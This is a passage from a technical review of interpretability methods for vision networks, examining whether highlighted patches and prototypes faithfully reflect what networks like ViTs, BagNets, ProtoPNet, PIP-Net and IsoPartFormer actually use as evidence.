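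The study also bears on the dispute about high-norm tokens. In ViT-L/14, features with high scores had an average activation of 172 at high-norm tokens and 2.7 at ordinary ones. Local features were less active at high-norm tokens, averaging 25 compared with 52 at ordinary ones, so the longer vectors can't be the whole explanation. The high-norm tokens also moved unpredictably when the image shifted by a single square, and the same happened in DINOv2 and two other networks. If these tokens mainly stored the texture of their own squares, they should have stayed where they were. These results fit Darcet and colleagues' account better than Varma and colleagues', although the networks and layers were different.

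However, a feature with a low score may still depend on its surroundings. The two crops contain nearly the same picture, so anything in the middle of the image appears in both. DINOv2's background concept for rabbits could stay on the same patch of grass after the shift and count as local, because the rabbit is still there. The score reliably detects features that move to a different part of the picture when the crop shifts, but detecting a feature that depends on context in the same way in both crops requires changing the rest of the picture.

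### When one part of an object stands in for another

A token that stays on the correct part of an object may still hold information about other parts. Birds with a certain beak colour often have a matching leg colour, so a network can learn to record both wherever it sees either. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares this to metonymy, the figure of speech in which one thing stands for something related, as "the crown" stands for a monarch.

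They tested it on photographs of birds and faces labelled with attributes such as wing colour or the presence of a hat. They divided each bird or face into parts, averaged the tokens of each part and trained a simple classifier to predict all the attributes from that average. They then measured part specificity, which is how much better an attribute is predicted from the part it belongs to than from the other parts. If the precision for head attributes were 0.50 using the head's tokens and 0.47 using those of other parts, the specificity would be 0.03.

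A low figure could just mean that the parts of real birds resemble each other. To separate this resemblance from mixing inside the network, the researchers compared two procedures. Late masking runs the whole image through the network and then selects the tokens of one part, as most explanation methods do. Early masking blocks attention between parts at every layer, so a part's tokens can't receive information from the others. Resemblance can therefore affect the results of both procedures, while mixing affects only late masking.

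| Network | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

With late masking, the wrong part was almost as informative as the right one in every network. Among the seven networks that Aniraj and colleagues could test both ways, the gain from early masking for birds ranged from 1.2 to 3.7 times and was typically nearer two, although they summarise it as about threefold. For faces, the gain was between 4 and 15 times. The difference makes sense because a bird's head and wing often match in colour, whereas knowing whether someone is wearing a hat doesn't help much in predicting whether they are smiling.

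Blocking attention also puts the network in a situation that never occurred in training. But any resulting damage should affect the correct part as well as the incorrect ones, so it can't easily explain why the gap between them widened.

The study shows that the wing's tokens contain information about the beak, but not that the network uses it there. A classifier trained to find this information can pick up faint traces that no feature responds to. The result is most worrying for methods that train their own classifiers on such tokens, because they can display a wing while relying on information about the beak.

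On chest X-rays, Aniraj and colleagues checked whether the part that most strongly predicted a condition overlapped the area that radiologists had marked. In a network specialised in X-rays, the two overlapped 53% of the time with late masking and 62% with early masking.

They also trained a two-stage network whose first stage finds the parts and whose second stage examines each one in isolation. Its best version reached 76%, compared with 58% for a single stage. The researchers attribute the improvement to the isolation, but another version with equally strict isolation reached only 56%. The best version also produced larger parts, and because the measure counts any overlap, larger parts would score better even if they were no more accurate.

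Isolation also slows the network and can reduce its accuracy. The two-stage network processes 143 images per second instead of 310. Using only the isolated parts reduced the precision of attribute predictions from 72.0% to 63.5% for faces and from 34.7% to 34.2% for birds. On X-rays, a standard accuracy measure fell from 87.6 to 81.0. Combining both stages raised the X-ray score to 88.4, which the researchers present as evidence that users don't have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. But the guarantee doesn't apply to the combined prediction, because it includes a stage that processes the whole image.

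### Concepts inferred from other content

Some concepts don't correspond directly to any particular pixels in an image. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, studied how CLIP and DINO networks recognise abstract ideas such as "angry" in simple icons. They traced the answer back through the layers and found that features for colours and shapes came first, then features for concrete things such as fire, and finally the abstract concept. Altering the concrete features confirmed that they contributed to the result. Networks may recognise "despair" in photographs in much the same way, with pills and a frown as the concrete evidence, although photographs have far more background, which can complicate the process.

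Ding and colleagues also label features differently, by averaging a feature's activation over the whole icon and checking which visible things it tends to accompany. This avoids assuming that the cause lies under the most active token, but it can't show where the cause is, and it may still confuse things that often appear together.

A network may also recognise an ordinary object partly from its surroundings. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) erased concepts from a network's internal vector for an image, rather than from the image itself, and checked whether the network's answer changed. For some photographs of ships, the answer stayed the same when they erased every concept on their list except "harbour". For some photographs of deer, keeping only "forest" was enough. A patch showing only the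 ship or the deer could leave this evidence out.

This doesn't prove that the network inferred the ship from the harbour. Canizales and colleagues measure a concept's strength by how closely the image's vector aligns with a vector made from captions. The vectors for "ship" and "harbour" may point in similar directions, so keeping "harbour" could also preserve some of the evidence from the ship. A more direct test would remove the ship from the photograph and check whether the network still represents one. But as *What is Missing?* (2026) points out, removing something from a photograph means filling the hole with something else, which may introduce new concepts. For example, filling the hole with grey would still leave the ship's outline.

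*What is Missing?* is mainly about units that respond to the absence of a concept. Inserting that concept into an image that strongly activates such a unit lowers the unit's activation. The patches that activate the unit most can't reveal this, because they show only what is present. A researcher would have to look at images with low activations too, or insert candidate objects and check whether the activation drops.

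### When the most active patch is a fair label

The evidence largely supports the view that most features are local, which is one defense of the usual practice. Han and colleagues found no mismatch for about 86% of the features they inspected in the worst layer, and between 68% and 85% of features in the three CLIP networks stayed in place when the image shifted. In the early layers, a feature can often be understood only from its most active patch.

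But these percentages count features, not published patches. Researchers tend to select features with striking meanings, and in Han and colleagues' study the mismatches in the late layers were mostly abstract or compositional features. The share of misleading patches in published figures could therefore be higher than the share of non-local features in a network, though no one in these studies has measured it.

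The most active patch is a fair label if the activation comes from the pixels in that patch and would persist in different surroundings. As a quick first check, a researcher can shift the image by one patch and see whether the activation stays on the same content. The researcher can then trace the activation back to the image and see whether the highest scores fall on the most active patch. Neither check rules out a consistent dependence on context, so the researcher should finally change the rest of the image, either by placing the patch in other photographs or by removing the other tokens. If a feature for barred feathers is still active on the wing when the branch, the sky and the bird's head are gone, a patch of wing is a reasonable illustration.

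For features that fail, the whole photograph is a better illustration than any crop, with the active square and the squares that caused the activation marked in different colours. For "Despair", the photograph would show the floor, the pills and the frowning face together.

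## Networks that judge each patch separately

If a network computes the evidence for each patch from that patch's pixels alone, the evidence can't depend on context. Researchers have to build and train such a network for the purpose, so this approach can't explain networks already in use. It also tends to lower accuracy somewhat, because the network can't use one part of a photograph to interpret another.

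### BagNets

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks of this kind by modifying a ResNet-50. They replaced many of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which don't widen the receptive field. This shrank the receptive field at the last layer from 483 pixels to 33, 17 or 9, depending on the version. They called the networks BagNets after older "bag-of-features" models, which counted small visual patterns in an image and ignored their arrangement.

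BagNet-33 computes 2,048 features for each 33 × 33 window, and a linear classifier turns them into a score for every class. The score for the whole image is the plain average over its N windows:

score_c = (1/N) · Σ_n v_c · f(window_n)

Here, f gives a window's features and v_c holds the weights for class c. A window covers about 2% of a 224 × 224 input, almost the same as the grid square in the bird example. That square left out most of the pixels that could affect the VGG16 cell, but a BagNet-33 patch of this size contains every pixel that can affect the window's features.

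Averaging also lets us predict the effect of removing parts of an image, which the exact sums of B-cos networks did not. If covering the beak lowers the "bird" score by 0.3 and covering the tail lowers it by 0.2, covering both lowers it by 0.5, as long as the beak and tail are more than 33 pixels apart. Brendel and Bethge checked whether ordinary networks behave the same way. They covered about a quarter of each image with separate squares and compared the combined effect with the sum of the individual effects. VGG16 showed few interactions between regions more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

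BagNet-33 had the correct ImageNet class among its top five predictions 87.6% of the time, and BagNet-17 did 80.5% of the time. VGG16 scored 90.1%, so limiting the evidence to tiny patches reduced accuracy surprisingly little by the standards of the time. BagNets are slower, however, because they shrink their feature maps less. They process about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for an ordinary ResNet-50.

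The windows with the highest scores can explain mistakes. BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs were holding up their catch. BagNet-33 mistook a thimble for a gas mask, and small pieces of the thimble look like a gas mask. BagNets also can't check whether the pieces fit together. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

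### Limiting the receptive field of a prototype network

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* applies a similar limit to networks like ProtoPNet. Its version, PixPNet, takes activations from a layer where the receptive field is still fairly small. To choose the layer, the researchers trained several standard networks on a subset of ImageNet and compared accuracy with receptive field size at different depths. They wanted what they call a "Goldilocks" zone, where the field is small enough to show a part of an object but large enough to classify it.

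PixPNet gives every pixel in a cell's receptive field that cell's similarity score, instead of upsampling. Where receptive fields overlap, it keeps the highest score. The table shows its accuracy on CUB, the dataset of 200 bird species that most prototype networks use.

| Layers used | Average share of the image in a receptive field | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13, first four blocks | 9.7% | 75.3% |
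| VGG13, all five blocks | 33.5% | 78.1% |
| VGG16, first four blocks | 15.7% | 76.4% |
| VGG16, all five blocks | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| ResNeXt, first three stages | 100% | 81.8% |

Stopping one block earlier lowers accuracy by about three percentage points in either VGG network. Some of that loss probably comes from having fewer layers rather than a smaller field. The smallest field in the table is 76 pixels wide, which could reasonably contain a bird's head. The claim to locate parts is less convincing for the versions with fields of 52.5% or 100%, even though their boxes accurately show what the network could use.

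ProtoPNet's best published accuracy on CUB is 80.2%, with photographs cropped to the bird. PixPNet used uncropped photographs, which are harder to classify. The PixPNet researchers also found that the code for ProtoPNet and its successors used test accuracy to guide training, which can inflate the reported result.

The researchers tested the patches by starting from random noise and restoring the image's pixels. With the first four blocks of VGG13, the similarity score recovered after 13% of the pixels were restored using PixPNet's map, compared with 84% using upsampling. This result is partly guaranteed by construction, because a cell must return to its original value once its whole receptive field is restored. The test confirms that the map is in the right place, but it can't show which pixels inside the field mattered.

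### Running the network on segments

*ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) cuts out the box around each segment of a photograph, enlarges it and runs a ResNet-50 on it separately. Unlike ACE and CRAFT, ProtoMask trains the network on these enlarged pieces, so they aren't off-distribution for it. The network turns each piece into a single vector and compares that vector with the prototypes.

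With segments from SAM2, the successor to the Segment Anything Model, ProtoMask classified 73.0% of CUB photographs correctly. ProtoPNet scored 68.6% and PIP-Net, another prototype network, scored 74.4%, but both had the advantage of photographs cropped to the bird with hand-drawn boxes. Without cropping, ProtoPNet scored 63.5% and PIP-Net 71.8%. Meinert and colleagues trained all the networks with the same routine and didn't optimise it for each one, so every network might be able to score higher.

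The choice of segments matters a great deal. With SLIT, a tool that tends to produce finer segments, ProtoMask's accuracy was only 60.1%.

In ProtoMask, nothing outside the box can affect a prototype's score, but the box may contain most of the bird. The highlighted regions covered 43% of the bird on average, compared with 10% for ProtoPNet. ProtoMask's prototypes also matched the same body part less consistently, scoring 6% against ProtoPNet's 47%. Meinert and colleagues blame the segmentation, which rarely divides two birds of the same species in the same way. Viewers can therefore see exactly what the network processed but may not know which part of a bird the prototype represents.

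### A local patch with the wrong name

A small receptive field also doesn't guarantee that a patch matches its label. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* examines concept bottleneck networks, which score named attributes such as "has a red wing" and then use those scores to identify a bird's species. Users are supposed to be able to check or correct each attribute.

The audit replaced the usual ResNet-50 with BagNets, so that each attribute's score came from a single small window. It then trained a simple classifier to predict the species from the scores alone.

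| Network | Attributes predicted correctly | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 76.2% | 16% |

The best classifier trained on people's attribute labels for each photograph identified only 37.5% of the species. Those labels are noisy, so 37.5% isn't a strict limit, but ResNet-50's 72% suggests that its scores contain much more information than the named attributes. A score for "red wing" could, for example, also carry information about the head. BagNet-33's scores contain about as much information as the labels do. The two networks differ in more than their receptive fields, so the audit doesn't attribute the whole difference to locality.

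BagNet-33 still used the wrong body parts to predict attributes. In the standard version of the dataset, every photograph of a species has the same attribute labels, including those for the wing when it is out of sight. A network can therefore get the "wing" label right by recognising the species from its head. The highest-scoring window was near the correct part for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head attributes by 0.755 on average, while blurring another part lowered the scores of that part's attributes by only 0.135.

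With labels made separately for each photograph, the share of body attributes near the correct part rose to 46%, but the shares for tails and legs were still only 8% and 4%.

If a network that judges each patch separately displayed a patch of a blue jay's head for a wing attribute, the patch would still be faithful, because it shows exactly the pixels that produced the score. The mistake would be in the attribute's name. In a network with a large receptive field, a researcher would first have to find out whether the patch or the name was wrong.

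### Testing transformers one region at a time

*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) applied the same idea to vision transformers. It first measured how much existing networks depend on information that self-attention brings in from outside the explained region.

Their audit runs each network on one explained region at a time. It keeps the region's tokens, the class token and any registers, and removes all others before the first layer. The researchers first measured accuracy with the network's original weights, then retrained its last layers and final classifier on isolated regions and measured accuracy again.

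They tested a transformer version of ProtoPNet and four other networks that explain their answers through parts or prototypes: ProtoPFormer, ProtoViT, PDiscoFormer and one by Zhu and colleagues. They also tested SOP, which already processes groups of features separately. The table gives the results for CUB.

| Network | Original | Regions isolated | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
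| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues' network | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |

On CUB, only ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT lose more than half of their accuracy under isolation, although Tomczyk and colleagues write that every part- or prototype-based network loses most of its accuracy. The drops are still large, but they could be because the networks relied on information outside the region, or because they responded badly to a region on its own, which is unlike the images they were trained on.

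Retraining helps separate the two causes. PDiscoFormer recovered 29 of the 33 percentage points it had lost, so its regions contained nearly all the information it needed, although the original network may still have used the surroundings. ProtoViT remained 67 points below its original accuracy, which suggests that its regions lack much of the evidence. More extensive retraining might have recovered more accuracy.

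The retrained results also cast doubt on some of the original ones. On an aircraft dataset, PDiscoFormer's accuracy rose from 50.6% before isolation to 84.7% after retraining. Isolation can't have given the model new information, so its original training was probably poorly suited to that dataset.

ProtoViT's accuracy fell to 0.7%, which is close to random guessing, so the researchers ran a control. They replaced its regions, which are local neighbourhoods of tokens, with their own set of parts that together cover the whole bird. Its accuracy on CUB was then 44.8%. They conclude that the audit itself didn't cause the collapse. The result also depends strongly on the chosen regions, so the 0.7% reflects more than ProtoViT's dependence on context.

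### Two measures of borrowed evidence

The researchers also measured context dependence by changing pixels instead of removing tokens. Suppose a network reports evidence e_n(x) for region n in image x. Let x_n be a copy with every other region removed, and x_−n a copy with only region n removed. Removing a region here means replacing it with the average colour, a blurred copy or noise. The two measures are:

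cross-part conflation = Σ_n |e_n(x_n) − e_n(x)| / Σ_n |e_n(x)|

retained evidence = Σ_n |e_n(x_−n)| / Σ_n |e_n(x)|

Suppose a network gives a bird's head a score of 6 and its wing a score of 4. When each part is shown alone, the head scores 4.5 and the wing scores 3, so the conflation is (1.5 + 1)/10, or 25%. If the head's score is still 5 after the head is removed, and the wing's score is still 3 after the wing is removed, the retained evidence is (5 + 3)/10, or 80%.

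| Network | Conflation | Retained evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 49.0% | 83.7% |
| ProtoPFormer | 33.9% | 83.7% |
| ProtoViT | 9.8% | 82.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 42.8% | 66.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues' network | 20.7% | 85.6% |
| SOP | 1.7% | 11.6% |

These figures are for 200 CUB photographs, with the average colour as the fill. Using blur or noise instead changed the values, but most networks still assigned a part most of its evidence after its pixels were replaced.

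ProtoViT has the lowest conflation of the first five networks but did worst when its regions were isolated, possibly because both measures depend on the zero point of a network's scoring scale. Adding the same constant to all the scores would lower the conflation and raise the retained evidence without changing any answer. Comparing networks with different scoring formulas is therefore less reliable than comparing two versions of one network.

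### IsoPartFormer

Tomczyk and colleagues then built a network, IsoPartFormer, that processes parts separately from the start. It divides the object into six parts, which it learns to find without part labels. It runs a DINOv2 transformer on each part's tokens alone, shifting their positions so that the part is at the centre of the grid. It then averages the resulting tokens to get the part's descriptor, f_k.

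Some information appears only when two parts are considered together, so the network also computes a descriptor f_uv for each of the 15 possible pairs. It processes the two parts separately through most of the transformer, and their tokens interact only in the last layers (4 of the 40 in the main version). This interaction doesn't change the descriptors of the individual parts.

Each species c has a learned prototype P for every part and Q for every pair. The network compares them with the descriptors using the cosine, which is 1 for a perfect match:

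part term = s · w_k · (cos(f_k, P_ck) − 1)

pair term = (s′ / number of pairs) · (cos(f_uv, Q_c,uv) − 1)

The parts and pairs form a graph, so the researchers call their terms node and edge terms. The scales s and s′ are learned, and w_k is the part's share of the object's area. The species' score is the sum of all the terms.

Suppose s is 10 and the head covers 20% of the bird. If the head's cosine is 0.9 with the blue jay's head prototype and 0.5 with the magpie's, it contributes 10 × 0.2 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.2 to the blue jay score and 10 × 0.2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1.0 to the magpie score. The head therefore raises the blue jay's score by 0.8 relative to the magpie's. The displayed explanation uses a similar difference, between the predicted species and the average of its three closest rivals.

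The main version was 91.9% accurate on CUB, compared with 92.6% for a version with full attention between parts. Isolating the parts lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on aircraft and 1.7 on cars.

IsoPartFormer averaged 94.3% over 11 datasets, while the best earlier explainable network, which doesn't isolate patches, averaged 93.7%. But IsoPartFormer used a larger transformer. Its smaller version, which matches the earlier network in size, averaged 93.0%. The results therefore show that isolating patches can reduce accuracy only slightly, but not that it beats ordinary attention when the networks are the same size.

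IsoPartFormer had zero conflation, compared with 20.4% for the version with full attention. Its retained evidence was 5.9% when the region was filled with the average colour and 18.8% when it was blurred. This evidence comes from the altered region itself, because a blurred wing can still look a little like a wing.

The researchers next tested whether a part's claimed contribution predicts the effect of removing it from the image. The rank correlation between the two was 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings. The best competitor, PDiscoFormer, scored 0.34. A separate breakdown of the network's components lists 0.90 for what appears to be the same measure, so the exact value is a little uncertain.

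The design should produce a high correlation, because removing a part changes only that part's own term and its five pair terms. The comparison with other versions of the same network is more informative. Before any fine-tuning, isolating the parts raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.85, whereas fine-tuning with full attention lowered it to 0.31. SOP scored only 0.04 despite its low conflation, so processing regions separately isn't enough to make their claimed contributions predict the effects of removing them.

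In another test, the researchers replaced one part of a bird with the same part from another species. The new part pointed to the new species in 57% to 80% of cases on the datasets of closely related classes, and to the original species in at most 0.5%. The terms for the other parts changed by no more than 0.044.

A pilot study with 33 people gave weaker results. Participants saw an explanation and tried to pick the bird's true species from four candidates. They were right 43.4% of the time with IsoPartFormer, 40.4% with Grad-CAM, 39.4% with ProtoViT and 25.3% with PDiscoFormer. They also predicted the network's own answer most often with IsoPartFormer (51.5%, compared with 46.5% for ProtoViT). The percentages fit 99 answers per method, so IsoPartFormer's lead over Grad-CAM in picking the true species is three answers. The researchers report a significant difference only with PDiscoFormer,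 where participants did no better than chance.

*Keeping Parts Honest* is a recent preprint whose code was not yet public when it appeared, so other groups have had little chance to check its results.

### Does the guarantee cover where a part is?

IsoPartFormer isolates the parts only after locating them. It draws their boundaries using features that a transformer computed from the whole image. A change to the tail could therefore move the boundary of the head and alter which pixels contribute to the head's term.

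The boundaries could also carry information about the species. The researchers trained the part finder partly by having it classify images, which rewards divisions that help tell classes apart. If it recognised a species from its tail and therefore drew the head slightly differently, the outline of the head could indicate the species. This is only a possibility, but isolating the tokens afterwards wouldn't prevent it.

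The weight w_k also depends on pixels outside the part. Suppose the head covers 100 of the bird's 500 squares, so its weight is 20%. If a branch hides the tail, which covers another 100 squares, the head's weight rises to 25% and its term grows by a quarter, although the head looks the same. The claim that each term depends only on its own patches is therefore exact only if the boundaries and areas stay fixed. The measured conflation of exactly zero suggests that the researchers kept them fixed in that test.

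Aniraj and colleagues' two-stage network has the same limitation. Its first stage finds the parts from whole-image features, and in one version, training also adjusts the part boundaries based on the second stage's errors. ProtoMask depends on a segmentation tool that processes the whole image. BagNets and PixPNet avoid the problem because the positions of their windows don't depend on the image.

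Researchers could measure the effect by changing pixels outside a part, finding all the parts again and checking how much that part's term changes. They could also train a classifier on the outlines alone. If it identified species well, the outlines would contain information that the displayed patches don't make obvious.

### When a part needs its surroundings

Some objects are hard to recognise from separate pieces. In the concept bottleneck audit, the network predicted attributes less accurately as its receptive field shrank, because shapes and patterns often extend beyond a small window. The audit also accepts Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that networks may need extra information when their list of concepts is incomplete.

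Adding the pairs to an intermediate version of IsoPartFormer raised accuracy on CUB by only 0.8 points overall, but by 2.9 points on the quarter of photographs where individual parts were most ambiguous. Most birds in the dataset are apparently recognisable from their separate parts, but a minority are easier to identify from combinations of parts.

The background can be useful evidence too. IsoPartFormer, which processes only the object, scored 93.6% on a dataset of everyday objects, while the best network with full context scored 96.8%. Tomczyk and colleagues suggest that backgrounds may help with classes such as ships and aircraft. Whether a network should use them depends on its purpose. A network that labels a photo collection can reasonably treat water as evidence of a ship, but one that inspects ships in dry dock shouldn't need it.

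Showing pairs as separate terms is a sensible compromise, because the network can use some context and the viewer can still see which parts supplied it. However, a pattern that requires three parts at once has no term of its own. The network also centres each part before processing it, and the formula for a pair doesn't include how far apart the two parts were or which was above the other. IsoPartFormer could learn that a certain beak goes with a certain wing, but it would have little way of detecting that the beak was in the wrong place.

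## What people see in a patch that is in the right place

IsoPartFormer can guarantee which pixels produced a score, but a viewer still has to guess whether the network responded to their colour, texture, shape or position.

The network may not rely on what a viewer notices in a patch. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, cite evidence that people judge similarity largely by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet often rely on texture. But the property most useful to people depends on the class. In *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (2022), participants classified images reduced to a single property. For classes that differ mainly in texture, they were right 40% of the time from texture alone and 33% from shape alone.

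### Turning features back into images

Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2013) gave an early demonstration of the problem in *HOGgles*. They studied object detectors, which scan a photograph for things such as cars and chairs. The detectors used hand-designed features rather than learned ones. These features, called HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), record the directions of the edges in each small cell of a patch and ignore the overall brightness.

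One detector had confidently reported a car in a patch of sea water. To find out why, the researchers tried to recover an image from the patch's HOG features. Many images share the same features, so there is no exact way back. They therefore learned two matching sets of about 1,000 building blocks, U for images and V for HOG features. For a patch with features y, they looked for the mixture α that minimises

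‖Vα − y‖²

with a limit on the total size of the entries in α. Applying the same mixture to the image blocks gives the picture Uα.

The picture recovered from the sea water looked like a car. In other confident mistakes, a chair detector had responded to buses and a person detector to cherries, and the recovered pictures looked like chairs and people. Someone who saw only the original patches would not have been able to explain these errors.

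The researchers then asked online workers to do the detector's task of deciding whether patches showed a given object. For each category, they collected about 5,000 patches that the detector had scored highly, around a fifth of which showed the object. Twenty-five people judged the picture recovered from each patch. The table gives the average precision, which is 1 when every patch that shows the object ranks above every patch that doesn't.

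| Category | People, recovered pictures | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Cat | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Car | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Person | 0.69 | 0.79 |

When people judged the original chair patches instead, they scored 0.96. The original patches contain a lot of information that the detector never received, and a viewer can easily use it to invent a reason for the detector's answer.

Part of the gap between 0.63 and 0.96 may come from the recovered pictures, which lose fine detail that the features contain. The image blocks also come from real photographs, so they could make a picture look more realistic than the features justify. Vondrick and colleagues go too far in suggesting that better learning wouldn't remove these false detections. People beat the detector on chairs and cats using pictures made from the same features, so the detector wasn't using all the information in those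 features.

The features can also contain things that a viewer can't see. The picture recovered from the features of a photograph of a man in a dark room showed a wall, a lamp post and a chair that were invisible in the original. *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) later extended the method to the activations of convolutional networks.

### When a prototype matches something else

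ProtoPNet explains its decisions with pairs of patches that supposedly look alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) point out in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that this helps only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person does, and they tested both directions of this condition.

In one experiment, researchers took a correctly classified photograph of a bird and a prototype that matched its head. They searched for faint noise that would raise the prototype's similarity at another location and lower it at the head. No pixel value could change by more than 8 of 255 levels, which is too little for people to notice. In one example, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head. The network still identified the species correctly in all the examples shown.

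A box around the stomach would be in the right place here, because the pixels inside it produce the match. But the viewer can't see which property of those pixels matters.

In tests on 200 photographs, the attack succeeded on 99.5% with a ResNet-18 and 93% with a ResNet-34. The researchers counted a success if the noise moved any of the five best-matching prototypes, so the rate for a single prototype could be lower. Training the networks on deliberately disturbed images cut the success rates to 34% and 27%, respectively, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for the ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the ResNet-34. The results show that noise can move prototypes, but they don't measure how often this happens with ordinary photographs, which don't contain noise designed to do so.

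The other experiment is closer to everyday use. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint artefacts. This could happen by accident if a dataset combined images from different sources. They then gave the trained networks a test photograph with and without compression. The two versions looked almost the same to a person, but the similarity to the best-matching prototype was much lower without compression.

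| Network | Compressed as in training | No compression |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

These accuracies cover all 200 species, but half of the photographs are identical in both tests. ResNet-18's 35-point drop must therefore come from the other half, where accuracy fell by about 71 points. The network had learned to recognise the species in those photographs largely by their compression artefacts, while the display showed pairs of similar-looking bird parts.

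Compressing training images at random, regardless of species, reduced the difference between the two tests to less than 2 points. The similarity scores also became steadier, although some unexplained changes remained. This fix works only if the researcher already suspects compression.

### Finding out which property matters

Nauta and colleagues measure which property of a patch a prototype responds to by changing one property at a time:

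- **Hue:** they shift every pixel's colour, so a blue bird might become purple.
- **Saturation:** they average the image with a grey version of itself.
- **Contrast:** they average the image with a single shade of grey.
- **Shape:** they bend the image along a wave in both directions.
- **Texture:** they smooth away fine detail with a noise-removal filter.

They run each altered image through ProtoPNet and compare the prototype with the same cell as before. The importance of a property is the drop in similarity:

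importance = similarity to the original − similarity to the altered image

Suppose a prototype shows a blue jay's barred wing and scores 4.0 on a new photograph. The scores in this example are invented.

| Property changed | New similarity | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Saturation | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Shape | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Contrast | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Texture | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The prototype depends mainly on the bars and hardly at all on the blue, so a viewer who named it "blue wing" would be wrong.

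The researchers describe a prototype in general by averaging these importances over all the training images, giving more weight to images that match the prototype well. Suppose another photograph has no barred wing, so its similarity is only 0.5 and smoothing lowers it by 0.1. A plain average would put the importance of texture at 1.3. The weighted average is (2.5 × 4.0 + 0.1 × 0.5) ÷ 4.5, or about 2.2, because the second photograph is a poor guide to the prototype and gets little weight.

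In one real example, ProtoPNet matched a prototype from the spotted catbird to a patch of a different species with quite different colours. Both patches had a dotted pattern, and the scores showed that texture, contrast and shape produced the match, while hue was unimportant. A person might instead look for something green in both patches. For a prototype of a white pelican, however, the hue and shape of the beak mattered.

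The scores are most useful for revealing surprises like the catbird. They are less reliable for exact comparisons between properties, because there is no common scale for how much bending equals how much smoothing. The changes also overlap. Averaging an image with a single grey halves the differences between its colour channels, as the saturation change does, so a high score for contrast may partly reflect colour.

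Another difficulty is that ProtoPNet's similarity formula is steep near an exact match. This inflates the importance of every property on the training image that a prototype came from, and that image gets the most weight in the weighted average.

Nauta and colleagues leave out position because they think networks with pooling are insensitive to it. This is reasonable for birds in ordinary convolutional networks, but it would miss the position detectors found in vision transformers.

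### Training prototypes to match human perception

A researcher can try to train the network to learn clearer prototypes instead of explaining confusing ones afterwards. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues illustrate the need for this in *PIP-Net* (2023) with cartoons of children who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog. Training pushes networks such as ProtoPNet to share prototypes across all images of a class, so they could learn a single prototype for "happy" that responds to both the sun and the dog.

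PIP-Net gives each cell of the feature map a set of values, one per prototype, that add up to 1. Before it learns any classes, it trains on pairs of altered copies of the same image. The researchers choose alterations that leave the two copies looking similar to a person. For each cell, z′ and z″ are the values in the two copies, and the network minimises the average of

−log(z′ · z″)

If both copies give 0.9 to a "beak" prototype and 0.1 to a "wing" prototype, the product is 0.82 and the penalty is 0.20. If one copy gives 0.9 to "beak" and the other gives 0.9 to "wing", the product is 0.18 and the penalty rises to 1.71. The network could avoid this penalty by assigning every patch to the same prototype, so a second term encourages it to use each prototype at least once in every batch of images.

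Human judgement enters this procedure only through the choice of alterations; no one rates how similar patches are. The network is trained to treat two views of one patch as similar, but it is not directly trained to separate a head from a throat. Of the two kinds of mismatch Hoffmann and colleagues describe, the training addresses patches that look alike to people but different to the network, and does much less about the reverse.

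In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) found PIP-Net prototypes that still mix concepts. One combined heads and throats of different colours. They call a prototype inconsistent if its most active patches include two or more visually distinct groups of at least two patches each.

The usual measure, purity, is the share of a prototype's patches that show its most common body part, and it can miss this. PIP-Net reaches a purity of 0.92 with the ConvNeXt-Tiny network but only 0.63 with ResNet-50. A prototype with eight heads and two throats among its top ten patches would have a purity of 0.8, which sounds good, but it would count as inconsistent. A prototype whose top ten patches were all heads, five red and five blue, would have perfect purity.

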